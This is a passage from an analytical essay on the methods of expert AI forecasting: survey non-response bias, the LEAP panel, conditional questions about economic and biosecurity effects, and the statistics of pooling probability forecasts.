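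A modest difference in willingness to reply could move a date a long way. Suppose that a share s of all researchers expect HLMI before a certain year, and that they are k times as likely as everyone else to answer the survey. Their share of the respondents is then

ks / (ks + 1 − s)

If 40% of researchers expect HLMI before 2047 and they are one and a half times as likely to answer as the rest, they make up 50% of respondents. The survey's median is then 2047, although most researchers expect a later date. This would happen with an overall response rate of 15% if 18.75% of the first group and 12.5% of the second replied. An organiser could not detect the difference from the overall rate alone.

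In its FAQ, AI Impacts defends its 15% response rate as normal for such a survey. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26%, but an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 got 4%. These comparisons show that AI Impacts recruited competently, but not that the 85% who didn't respond think like those who did.

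The more useful part of the reply is a series of checks, mostly on the extinction answers. AI Impacts checked whether unworried people gave up when they reached those questions, and found that 95% of people who answered anything in 2023 reached the final page. It also calculated the median in the worst case, where everyone who left early or skipped the question was among the least worried, and it was still 5%.

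People might also have declined to take part because they guessed what the survey would ask. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. In 2022, AI Impacts tried invitations with different logos and affiliations, including MIRI's. It found no systematic difference in response, though it admits this was not a careful experiment.

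The most persuasive check uses only the respondents with little interest in the subject. Among those who told AI Impacts they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability given for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%. Campaigners for AI safety can't have produced that figure, because hardly any of them would describe themselves that way.

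This deals well with the complaint about worried respondents, but it protects the date forecasts less. Many people enter 5% because it is a round number, so the median can stay at 5% even if the sample changes. Dates are more spread out, so the median date would move more easily. Removing people who worry about AI would also leave in anyone who is excited about the speed of AI progress, and keen to answer a survey on it, but has never thought much about its effects on society.

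AI Impacts compared the people who replied to its survey with those who didn't, which gives some evidence on whether non-response skewed the forecast dates. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier. Correcting for their lower response rate would therefore make the forecast date earlier, whereas critics of early dates suppose that correcting for non-response would make it later. Women were about 66% as likely to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. These comparisons can reveal bias only where opinion is related to a trait that researchers can look up, such as gender or education.

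Asking non-respondents for their reasons has not helped much. In 2024, AI Impacts included a link for people who didn't want to take part, but only 12 used it, too few to support any estimate. Two of them gave reasons connected with their opinions, including the objection that attention to long-term risks comes at the expense of existing problems.

AI Impacts suggests that paying some people much more than $50 would be a better test. An organiser could offer a random tenth of the sample $200 and compare the two groups' dates. If the larger payment doubled the response rate but the dates were nearly the same, the people who answered only for the extra money would have to hold much the same views as those who would have answered for $50. If the $200 group's date were five years later, readers would know the direction of the bias and something about its size. This test would cost more than comparing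 respondents' genders and countries, but it would measure differences in the forecasts directly.

### LEAP and changes of mind

LEAP's organisers send their panel a new set of questions, called a wave, about once a month, and collect rationales along with the numerical forecasts. Recent waves have covered robotics, security, the economy and the automation of AI research. Because most waves cover a new subject, the organisers have to repeat old questions to measure changes of opinion. They did this for the first time in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, with a question from the opening wave.

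Panellists forecast AI's effect on society by 2040 by dividing their probability among the levels of a scale that ranks credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. In Wave 8, experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Superforecasters gave similar answers of 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change | Median year for AGI, if before 2100 | 50% chance that AI can do eight-hour software tasks by |
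|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 | 2050 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 | 2047 | 2028 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 | – | 2037 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to every expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level. The average weights all steps on the scale equally, so moving from credit cards to electricity counts the same as moving from electricity to agriculture. The levels that people rated most likely don't depend on that assumption, and they also shifted upwards. The share of experts whose most likely level was 8 grew from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, level 8 replaced level 7, which had been the most common choice in 2025.

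The rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. If the changes were roughly bell-shaped, their standard deviation was about 0.9 points. At least 200 of the 264 people who answered both times must have been experts, because the panel has only about 60 superforecasters. The standard error of the experts' average change is therefore about 0.06, less than a third of the 0.20 rise.

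The matched answers also show individual changes that an average hides. 15% of participants raised their rating by more than one point, while 11% lowered theirs by more than one. A repeated survey without matched answers could have detected the small overall rise, but not that about a quarter of participants had changed their minds substantially, many of them in the opposite direction. An organiser would probably learn more from the rationales of those who became less impressed by AI than from those of the majority.

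The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' averages has also narrowed, from 0.36 points to 0.17. Both groups may have responded to the same events. But the institute publishes each wave's results, so superforecasters can read what the experts predicted before they answer again. As in a Delphi study, how much weight this kind of agreement deserves depends on how good the reasons for it are.

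The average also leaves out members who missed a wave. The panel has about 390 experts and superforecasters, so if its size has stayed roughly constant, a third of them missed at least one of the two waves. If the missing experts hadn't changed their minds, the average rise among all experts would have been about 0.13 instead of 0.20, though the conclusion would still hold.

The question on artificial general intelligence (AGI) shows opinion at only one point in time, because there is no earlier matched answer to compare it with. Superforecasters and experts both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, but the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. Superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks sooner than the experts did. This is surprising because superforecasters were the more sceptical group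 in the METR pilot, though that pilot had only ten of them and asked about different events.

LEAP's 2050 and ESPAI's 2047 are not directly comparable, so they don't show that experts have become slightly more cautious since 2023. The blogger thezvi stresses in *AI Impacts Survey* that ESPAI's HLMI requires machines to do every task, including physical ones. LEAP's AGI covers only non-physical work, so it should arrive earlier. LEAP's date is also conditional on agreement this century, and on that condition experts gave a 75% chance by 2065. With the 20% chance of no agreement included, the overall probability reaches 50% only in about 2057, ten years after the ESPAI date.

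LEAP's experts therefore gave a later date for what looks like an easier achievement, even though their opinion of AI's importance had risen over the preceding months. This is probably because the two studies asked different people about different things. LEAP includes economists and policy specialists, and its question depends on when a majority of colleagues will admit that AGI exists, which could be years after somebody builds it. The difference between the two studies' forecasts therefore does not measure a trend.

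The same caution applies to the mathematics forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that in LEAP's 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. Only months earlier, ESPAI's respondents had put the median date for a similar feat at 2054. Some experts may have become more confident in between, but we can't tell from these figures.

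### Choosing between the designs

AI Impacts paid about 2,000 people $50 each for its 2023 survey, or about $100,000 before staff time. A panel of 400 people paid the same $50 for each of ten waves a year would cost $200,000 a year, but only $20,000 per set of answers. A panel is therefore cheaper for an organiser with new questions every month, but a survey costs less for one who needs results only every two or three years.

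Panels are also faster, since the organisers already have the members' names, consent and payment details. Surveys can also be quick. AI Impacts collected the 2023 answers in October and released its paper the following January, though the 2024 results took 21 months. Forecasts in this field go out of date quickly, so an organiser should publish the main medians within weeks and leave the detailed analysis for later.

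Answering questions every month is a heavy burden for busy people. Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, calls his own forecasts for it "formal (if rushed)". One member's remark doesn't prove that the panel is tired, but a panellist who has lost interest can enter last time's number again, and the organiser will record a stable opinion. Shorter rationales, faster completion times and a growing share of unchanged answers would be warning signs. Organisers can reduce the burden by sending each question to a random half of the panel, as AI Impacts does within its survey, while still sending everyone the few questions they intend to repeat.

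Answering every month may also change panellists, who start to follow benchmarks they had never heard of and learn how their earlier forecasts turned out. Todd reports correcting two mistakes by the end of 2025, including giving too much weight to a return to the slower progress seen before 2024, and says that later forecasts were more accurate. This learning improves accuracy but makes the panel less typical of the profession it came from. Repeated questioning by itself does not seem to raise people's opinion of AI much, since the average in the public sample rose by only 0.07.

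To measure the effect properly, an organiser can replace part of the panel on a fixed schedule, such as a fifth of the members every six months, with new people from the same recruitment list. If the newcomers' first answers match those of members who have served for two years, being on the panel has probably not changed members' forecasts much. The organiser should also include one or two questions from a large survey word for word. For instance, LEAP's experts could answer ESPAI's question on HLMI, which would show how far the two groups differ when the wording is the same.

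Both current designs serve people without credentials poorly, for different reasons. A repeated survey needs a list to sample from. Lists of conference authors exist, but nobody keeps a list of self-taught engineers or independent forecasters, and an open invitation would attract a group like the 421 people who found their survey through X. ESPAI therefore can't easily include people without credentials without losing its main strength, which is that readers know whom it represents.

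A standing panel has no such obstacle, because the organiser needs to find each person only once. It can also give each person a forecasting record under their own name, which a survey can't. Someone who answers five checkable questions a month will have made 60 forecasts after a year, and as the outcomes come in, the organiser can compare that person with the professors on the same questions. LEAP already admits superforecasters based on such records, but it recruits its experts by prominence. It could add a third route for unknown applicants at little cost, keep their answers out of the headline figures for the first year, and then use their results to decide whether to include them.

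## Asking about effects on society

Sixty scored forecasts about AI systems would show how well a panellist predicts AI progress, but not how well they predict its effects on wages or public health. An economics doctorate is evidence of knowledge about how the economy would respond to AI, but not of knowledge about AI itself, and the reverse is true of a record of machine-learning research. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the report of a workshop on estimating AI risks, gives the shortage of people who know both as one reason participants wanted to find substitutes for human experts.

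Even eminent economists can give very different estimates of AI's economic effects. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who projects that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years, with Anton Korinek, whose scenarios reach economic growth of 18% a year. Acemoglu was estimating the effect of the AI adoption he considered realistic in the near term, while Korinek was modelling an economy that already had AGI, so their figures don't directly conflict. They may disagree mainly about which kind of AI is coming, a question that an economics degree doesn't settle.

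### Splitting the question

An organiser can separate the two kinds of disagreement with conditional questions. Panellists first give the chance of each of several levels of AI capability, and then the chance of the effect if that level arrives. If the scenarios cover every possibility and don't overlap, the overall chance of the effect is

P(effect) = Σ P(scenario) × P(effect if that scenario happens)

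Suppose panellists A and B are forecasting whether fewer than 58% of American adults will be working or looking for work in 2035. They agree about how likely this is in each scenario, but disagree about how fast AI will advance.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress | Overall chance of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the effect, according to both | 5% | 10% | 50% | – |
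| A's chance of each scenario | 20% | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| B's chance of each scenario | 60% | 30% | 10% | 11% |

A's overall figure is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.25. A and B both say 50% if progress is rapid, so evidence about AI could settle their dispute in a way that more labour economics could not. If the organiser had asked only for the overall chance, they would have seemed to disagree about the labour market. A third panellist might share B's doubts about AI but put the effect at 15%, 30% and 70% in the three scenarios. That person's overall chance would also be 25%, but for quite different reasons from A's.

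Splitting the question also lets an organiser ask AI researchers how likely each scenario is and specialists in the affected field what its effects would be. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a version of this approach, defining each level of capability by the difficulty of the tasks a language model can solve. Panellists in a Delphi study estimate the risk at each level, so they don't have to forecast AI progress, but they still need some knowledge of AI to infer what else such a model could do.

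### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues, from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities, based their study of economic effects on conditional questions. The study ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and they analysed answers from 69 economists, 27 AI industry staff, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

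The team contacted 4,866 experts, and only 147 (3%) finished. In their summary, Karger and colleagues call the participants "leading economists", but only two of the 69 came from the group they had recruited for being well known, while 24 came from the group working on AI. The economists who took part were younger and less cited than those invited. Reweighting the participants by experience and region made little difference to the main results.

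Panellists considered the three scenarios for 2030 that LEAP had used. In the moderate one, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer-service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14%. Their median forecasts were as follows.

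| Outcome in the US | Overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Workers' share of national income, 2050 | 50% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Median household income, 2050 | $93,175 | $91,864 | $95,142 | $100,000 |

The unemployment figures understate the disruption the economists expected in the labour market, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. The economists also forecast the share of adults who are working or looking for work, which was 62.6% in January 2025. Their median forecast for 2050 was 58.3% overall, 59.2% in the slow scenario and 55.0% in the rapid one. Their pooled answers also showed a risk that the median doesn't capture, a roughly one-in-seven chance that the share would fall below 45%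 by 2050 if progress was rapid.

The economists' growth forecasts are consistent with each other. Weighting the three scenario medians by the average chances they gave yields 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3, or about 2.5%, which matches their overall forecast. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 50% would lift that forecast only to about 2.8%, because these economists expected even AI that beats people at most tasks to add about one percentage point to growth. In their rationales, they often pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and trade wars.

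Other groups expected rapid progress to produce more growth than economists did, at least in the long run. For 2045–49, AI industry and policy specialists put annual growth in the rapid scenario at 5.3%, the public at 4.5%, superforecasters at 4.0% and economists at 3.5%. No group's median was close to the 30% that some writers on explosive growth discuss.

Karger and colleagues also surveyed forecasts and preferences separately. Economists expected a federal job guarantee to raise workforce participation more than any of the other five policies, yet only 13.7% of them supported it, compared with 57.1% of the public. An organiser who asked only which policies would work could easily mistake such a difference in values for a difference in expectations.

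### Whether forecasters disagree about AI or its effects

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compared published forecasts and concluded that they disagreed "about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues tested this on their own panel by fitting a probability distribution to each economist's answers and dividing the total variance into four parts.

| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Workforce participation, 2050 |
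|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about effects within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about effects within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

When forecasting growth, economists disagreed more than fifty times as much about AI's effects as about its capability, the opposite of what Cunningham concluded. Both disagreements were small compared with the uncertainty that individual economists expressed about their own forecasts.

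The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios. If one economist expects slow progress and another moderate progress, it therefore wrongly counts the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about effects. The error is probably small. If everyone agreed that moderate progress means 0.6 points more growth than slow progress, the spread in the probabilities the economists gave those two scenarios would explain only about 1% of the variance. Karger and colleagues also point out that two people may picture different technology when they read about "rapid" progress. Some panellists, for example, assumed that robots would lag behind other AI.

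More importantly, the result depends on how large the panel expects the effects to be. Suppose two people's probabilities of rapid progress differ by 30 percentage points. Their growth forecasts will differ by only 0.3 points if both expect rapid progress to add one point to growth, but by 3 points if both expect it to add ten. Few people on this panel expected effects that large, and the analysis capped growth at 10%. Cunningham could therefore be right about the wider public debate, which includes people who expect explosive growth, while Karger and colleagues are right about economists. The economists on LEAP's panel gave rapid progress twice the median probability that the study's economists did, but the two groups' growth and employment forecasts were much the same, which supports Karger and colleagues' reading.

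### Biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 study with similar questions about epidemics. The panel had 46 experts and 22 strong generalist forecasters. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Some had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, but most recruitment criteria concerned biology rather than AI.

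The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of fixing problems in laboratory experiments. The generalists' answers were similar.

Most panellists, though they knew the biology, thought AI would not match a top team until after 2030. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the study, explains that the high conditional estimate led the researchers to check whether it already had. Working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, they found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched a top team in April 2025, at least five years earlier than most panellists had forecast.

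Conditional questions limited the damage from this mistake. The overall estimate of 0.3% was out of date almost at once, because it relied on the panel's beliefs about when AI would acquire the skill. A policymaker could replace those beliefs with the test result and use the conditional estimate of 1.5% instead. The panel also estimated the effect of safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

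The experts' median estimate was slightly lower if half of non-experts could make a live virus than if an AI system did well on a test, even though the first condition seems much more dangerous. With 46 people, the difference could be due to chance. Panellists may also have raised their estimates several-fold in response to any alarming condition, without working through how each one would lead to an epidemic.

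*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the risk step by step, using historical cases and expert judgement. It estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI helped an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped attackers to plan. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar medians, but this is only modest support because they had seen the report's reasoning.

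A laboratory trial has since tested one step between AI capability and an epidemic. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict its results. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to have either internet access alone or internet access plus language models from mid-2025, and gave them eight weeks to complete three core molecular biology tasks.

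| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew most about laboratory work but made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. There were only 17 of them, so this is weak evidence against asking specialists. The earlier panel, in the 2025 study, underestimated how well AI would do on a test, while this one overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory. An organiser therefore can't correct such forecasts by moving them all in one direction. The trial also used only models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

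### The pilot on faster AI research

METR's pilot asked conditional questions about the pace of AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written to inform policymakers, cites the pilot's median probabilities of a threefold speed-up, which were 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. That passage does not mention how few people took part.

A threefold speed-up meant that AI would advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. METR measured progress in "effective compute", the computing power that developers would have needed to match a newer model if they had used older algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power and its algorithms are twice as efficient, effective compute has risen fourfold.

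Some conditions were much more informative than others. When panellists assumed that AI was outperforming people on month-long research projects, the gap between the two groups nearly closed, but only because the superforecasters raised their estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions only a rise to 18% among "forecasters", which could suggest that both groups had changed their minds. Assuming that AI had beaten people on a set of day-long research tasks made little difference to either group, because many panellists already expected that to happen by 2027. The groups moved apart when they assumed that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. The experts then thought a threefold speed-up more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

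The pilot's widest gap between experts and superforecasters was over extreme effects on society, and it remained when both groups assumed that AI progress had sped up. Judging by their rationales, the gap seems to reflect different assumptions about what AI could do as well as different views about society, because the question specified only the speed of progress. Experts generally took a threefold speed-up to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split on whether it did. A description of the resulting systems would have made the two groups' forecasts easier to compare.

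### Conditions that panellists find unlikely

An organiser can choose better conditions by estimating how much panellists would learn from each one. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI. The team turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight forecasters rated each question by how much they expected its outcome to change their minds, allowing for how likely each outcome was. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. The method was slow and expensive, so it best suits important topics.

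McCaslin and colleagues asked interviewees for events they considered at least 10% likely, which is sensible because people find it hard to reason about a world they don't expect. For example, the biological study asked panellists to suppose that AI matched the virologists in a test in early 2026. To be consistent, someone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% under that condition must give the condition at most a 20% chance, since a higher chance would push the overall risk above 0.3%. They then have to imagine why an unlikely event happened. They may picture AI advancing surprisingly fast in every field, and raise their estimate because of that wider advance. In reality, a model matched the virologists while many other things stayed the same.

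There is some evidence that the conditional estimate was too high for this reason. Parry and colleagues questioned their panel after o3 had matched the virologists, and the median chance of a major outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, even though their definition also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. This was a different group of people, and perhaps they hadn't heard about o3. But if the 1.5% reliably predicted how opinion would change, there should have been at least some increase. The best check is to ask the same panellists again once a condition has come true, and compare their new answers with their predictions.

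Conditions can also mislead because they are evidence about other things. The experts interviewed by McCaslin and colleagues thought extinction was more than twice as likely if AI systems seriously disrupted people's access to money, elections or housing by 2030. A reader objected that such a shock might make the world safer by prompting governments to act. One of the researchers replied that in another of the institute's studies, a similar group had lowered its estimates when asked to assume increasingly harmful incidents. Both answers can be reasonable, because a disaster is evidence that AI is dangerous but may also cause people to take precautions. Panellists therefore need to know whether to account for those precautions in their forecasts.

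The same distinction affects the economists' study. Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for about 10 million lost jobs by 2050 in the rapid scenario. They took the economists' participation forecast for the slow scenario (59.2%), subtracted the forecast for the rapid one (55.0%), and applied the difference to the adult population. But they warn that the two scenarios would probably differ in other ways too, such as politics or investment. The slow scenario also includes capable AI, so the comparison leaves out any jobs lost in both.

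### Effects that rarely resolve

At most one of the three scenarios will happen, so nobody can ever score the forecasts for the other two. Even the remaining forecasts will be hard to judge. Growth of 3% a year, for example, would fall well within the economists' ranges for both rapid and slower progress, and it could also result from a tax cut or a fall in energy prices.

Randomised trials avoid part of this problem because they include a comparison group. The laboratory trial could show how much language models helped novices, so panellists could learn how wrong they had been. Organisers should look for similar trials in workplaces, schools and hospitals and collect forecasts before the results arrive. These trials can test only some of the steps between a capability and its effect on society. After seeing the laboratory results, 26 of the 65 respondents to Parry and colleagues' second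 survey lowered their estimate of the chance of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

The outbreak forecasts themselves are almost impossible to check. If the true chance of an epidemic in 2028 is 1.5%, there is a 98.5% chance that none happens. If none does, a panellist who said 0.3% will get a better Brier score than one who correctly said 1.5%.

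## Combining the answers into one forecast

An organiser who has collected hundreds of answers about when an event will happen usually wants to publish one curve showing the chance that it happens by each year. To produce the curve, the organiser fits a probability distribution to each panellist's few answers, then combines, or pools, the distributions by a stated rule. Both steps add assumptions that no panellist made. The choice of pooling rule alone can nearly triple a probability calculated from the same answers.

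### Fitting a curve to each person's answers

ESPAI collects only three points from each respondent, and half the respondents give years while the other half give probabilities. Adamczewski explains that an organiser can combine the two halves only by turning each respondent's points into a full curve. Comparing survey rounds raises a similar problem, because "within 20 years" meant 2036 to someone answering in 2016 and 2043 to someone answering in 2023.

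AI Impacts used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and usually have a long tail on the right. Two numbers determine the shape of a gamma curve, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. Suppose a panellist gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 100. A gamma curve that passes through the last two points reaches 10% after about one year instead of 10.

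The fitting method can make this worse. AI Impacts chose the curve with the smallest squared gaps between stated and fitted probabilities, so a five-point gap counts the same anywhere on the scale. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The error is modest in percentage points, but the curve's odds were 777 times the respondent's. Adamczewski informally estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

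Adamczewski refitted the data with a measure that penalises such errors properly, and then with more flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither changed the combined result much. Most of the original fits were acceptable, though he admits he doesn't fully understand why the bad ones mattered so little.

Curve fitting is probably harmless in the middle of the range, but less so at the ends. LEAP's organisers fit a beta distribution to each panellist's low, middle and high values when the quantity has both a lower and an upper limit, as a percentage does, and a gamma distribution when it has only one. Half of each panellist's probability lies below the low value or above the high one, and the choice of curve determines how that half is spread. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* warns that its results may be less reliable in these outer ranges. An organiser who needs the year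 by which a panellist sees a 5% chance of an event should ask for it directly.

### The pooling rules

Suppose five panellists put the chance of some event by 2040 at 2%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 90%. The simplest rule is the arithmetic mean of the probabilities,

p̄ = (1/n) × Σ pᵢ

which gives 29%. The median is the middle answer, 10%.

Another rule works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The geometric mean of odds multiplies the n panellists' odds together and takes the nth root:

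R = (Π pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))^(1/n)

The pooled probability is then R/(1 + R). The five panellists' odds are 0.020, 0.053, 0.111, 0.667 and 9. Their geometric mean is 0.235, which is a probability of 19%.

Extremising moves a pooled probability away from 50% by raising the odds to a power a greater than 1:

p = Rᵃ/(1 + Rᵃ)

With a = 1.5, the odds fall from 0.235 to 0.114 and the forecast falls from 19% to 10%, which matches the median here only by coincidence.

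| Rule | Pooled forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 29% | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Median | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 19% | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised by 1.5 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Average of the panellists' own scores | – | 0.61 | 0.20 |

Lower scores are better, so of the four rules the mean does best if the event happens and worst if it doesn't. One outcome can't show which rule was right. The mean has the best expected score if events like this one happen more than about 24% of the time, the geometric mean of odds if they happen between about 15% and 24% of the time, and the median and the extremised forecast if they happen less often than that. To choose a rule, the organiser would need to know roughly the probability that the panel was asked to estimate.

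The mean has one guarantee that the other rules lack. If o is the outcome, 1 or 0, then

(p̄ − o)² = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − o)² − (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

The left side is the mean's Brier score, the first term on the right is the panellists' average score, and the last term measures how much the panellists disagree. The mean therefore always scores at least as well as the average panellist, and its advantage grows with disagreement. In the table, this advantage is 0.11 whether or not the event happens. The other three rules do worse than the average panellist if the event happens.

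### What each rule assumes

The arithmetic mean suits an organiser who thinks that one panellist is right but doesn't know which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for it with the example of someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and has no idea whom to trust. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the chance of the event is the arithmetic mean, 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds would give 3.2%.

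The mean also keeps the probabilities for a set of scenarios consistent. Suppose three panellists divide their probability between slow, moderate and rapid progress as 60/30/10, 20/70/10 and 10/30/60. The medians are 20%, 30% and 10%, which add up to only 60%, while the means add up to 100%. LEAP's organisers report means for their scenario questions for this reason, although they use medians nearly everywhere else.

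A few high answers dominate the mean when most people think an event is unlikely. That is why ESPAI reported a mean of 16.2% but a median of 5% for human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI. The median protects against typing errors and people who answer to make a point, but it ignores how far the other answers are from the middle. If the panellist who said 90% in the five-person example had said 11%, the median would still be 10%.

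The geometric mean of odds is much more sensitive than the arithmetic mean to very small and very large probabilities. If the lowest panellist says 0.2% instead of 2%, the geometric mean falls from 19% to 13%, while the arithmetic mean falls only from 29.4% to 29.0%. This is sensible if the panellist has good grounds for saying one chance in 500 rather than one in 50, but few people forecasting advanced AI have had any practice at telling such probabilities apart.

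A single answer of 0% would pull the geometric mean to 0%. Adamczewski couldn't apply it to ESPAI because many respondents had entered 0% or 100%, and for almost every year many of the fitted curves were too close to 0% or 100% for a computer to distinguish. One solution is to replace extreme answers with less extreme ones, but then the choice of limits determines the result. He found that with limits of about 10% and 90%, the geometric mean of odds roughly matched the arithmetic mean on this survey. Similarly, raising the five panellists' two lowest answers, 2% and 5%, to 10% gives a geometric mean of 28%, close to the arithmetic mean of 29%. Using the arithmetic mean is therefore a little like limiting every answer to between 10% and 90%, which Adamczewski considers too strict for a survey that itself asks about 10% and 90% chances.

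### Averaging dates

All these rules combine probabilities for a given year. An organiser can instead combine the years that panellists give for a certain probability. If tᵢ(q) is the year by which panellist i sees a chance q of the event, the pooled year is

T(q) = (1/n) × Σ tᵢ(q)

Suppose the same five panellists, starting with the most sceptical, gave the event a 50% chance of happening by 2150, 2100, 2080, 2045 and 2032. The average is 2081 and the median is 2080. If the first panellist had said 3150, the average would have been 2281 and the median would still have been 2080.

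Real answers are more extreme than that. Among ESPAI respondents who gave the number of years until a 50% chance of full automation of labour (FAOL), the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000. The event can't happen before today, but respondents can enter any later date, so a few of them can push the average far into the future.

Averaging dates can also produce a forecast that every panellist rejects. Suppose one is certain that the event will happen between 2030 and 2040, and another that it will happen between 2070 and 2080. Averaging their dates at each probability puts the event between 2050 and 2060, when both think it can't happen. Averaging their probabilities instead gives a 50% chance by 2040, no further chance until 2070, and the remaining 50% by 2080. The resulting curve looks strange, but it represents what they believe.

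Combining years and combining probabilities give the same curve when the median is used, so there is no need to choose between them. Adamczewski chose the median largely for that convenience.

### When extremising helps

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, found that powers above 1 improved the Brier scores of pooled forecasts about international events. One of their two explanations is random error near the ends of the scale. If the evidence justifies 99%, a panellist can be too high by at most one point but too low by up to 99, so random errors pull the mean, but not the median, towards 50%.

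The other explanation applies to every pooling rule. Panellists who know they have seen only part of the evidence sensibly avoid extreme probabilities. But the panel as a whole has seen more of the evidence than any one member, so it can justify more confidence than its average member has.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) gives an example of when a pooled forecast should be more confident than the individual forecasts. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks one at random, and two panellists each see it land heads once. Each correctly puts the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3, or odds of 2 to 1. If both saw the same toss, the best pooled forecast is still 2/3. If they saw different tosses, the coin has landed heads twice, and the best pooled forecast is 4/5, or odds of 4 to 1.

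Extremising with a power of 2 turns odds of 2 into odds of 4. This is exactly right if the two panellists saw different tosses and wrong if they saw the same one. Each panellist forecasts 2/3 in both cases, so an organiser can't tell from the forecasts alone which case applies and has to find out where the panellists got their information.

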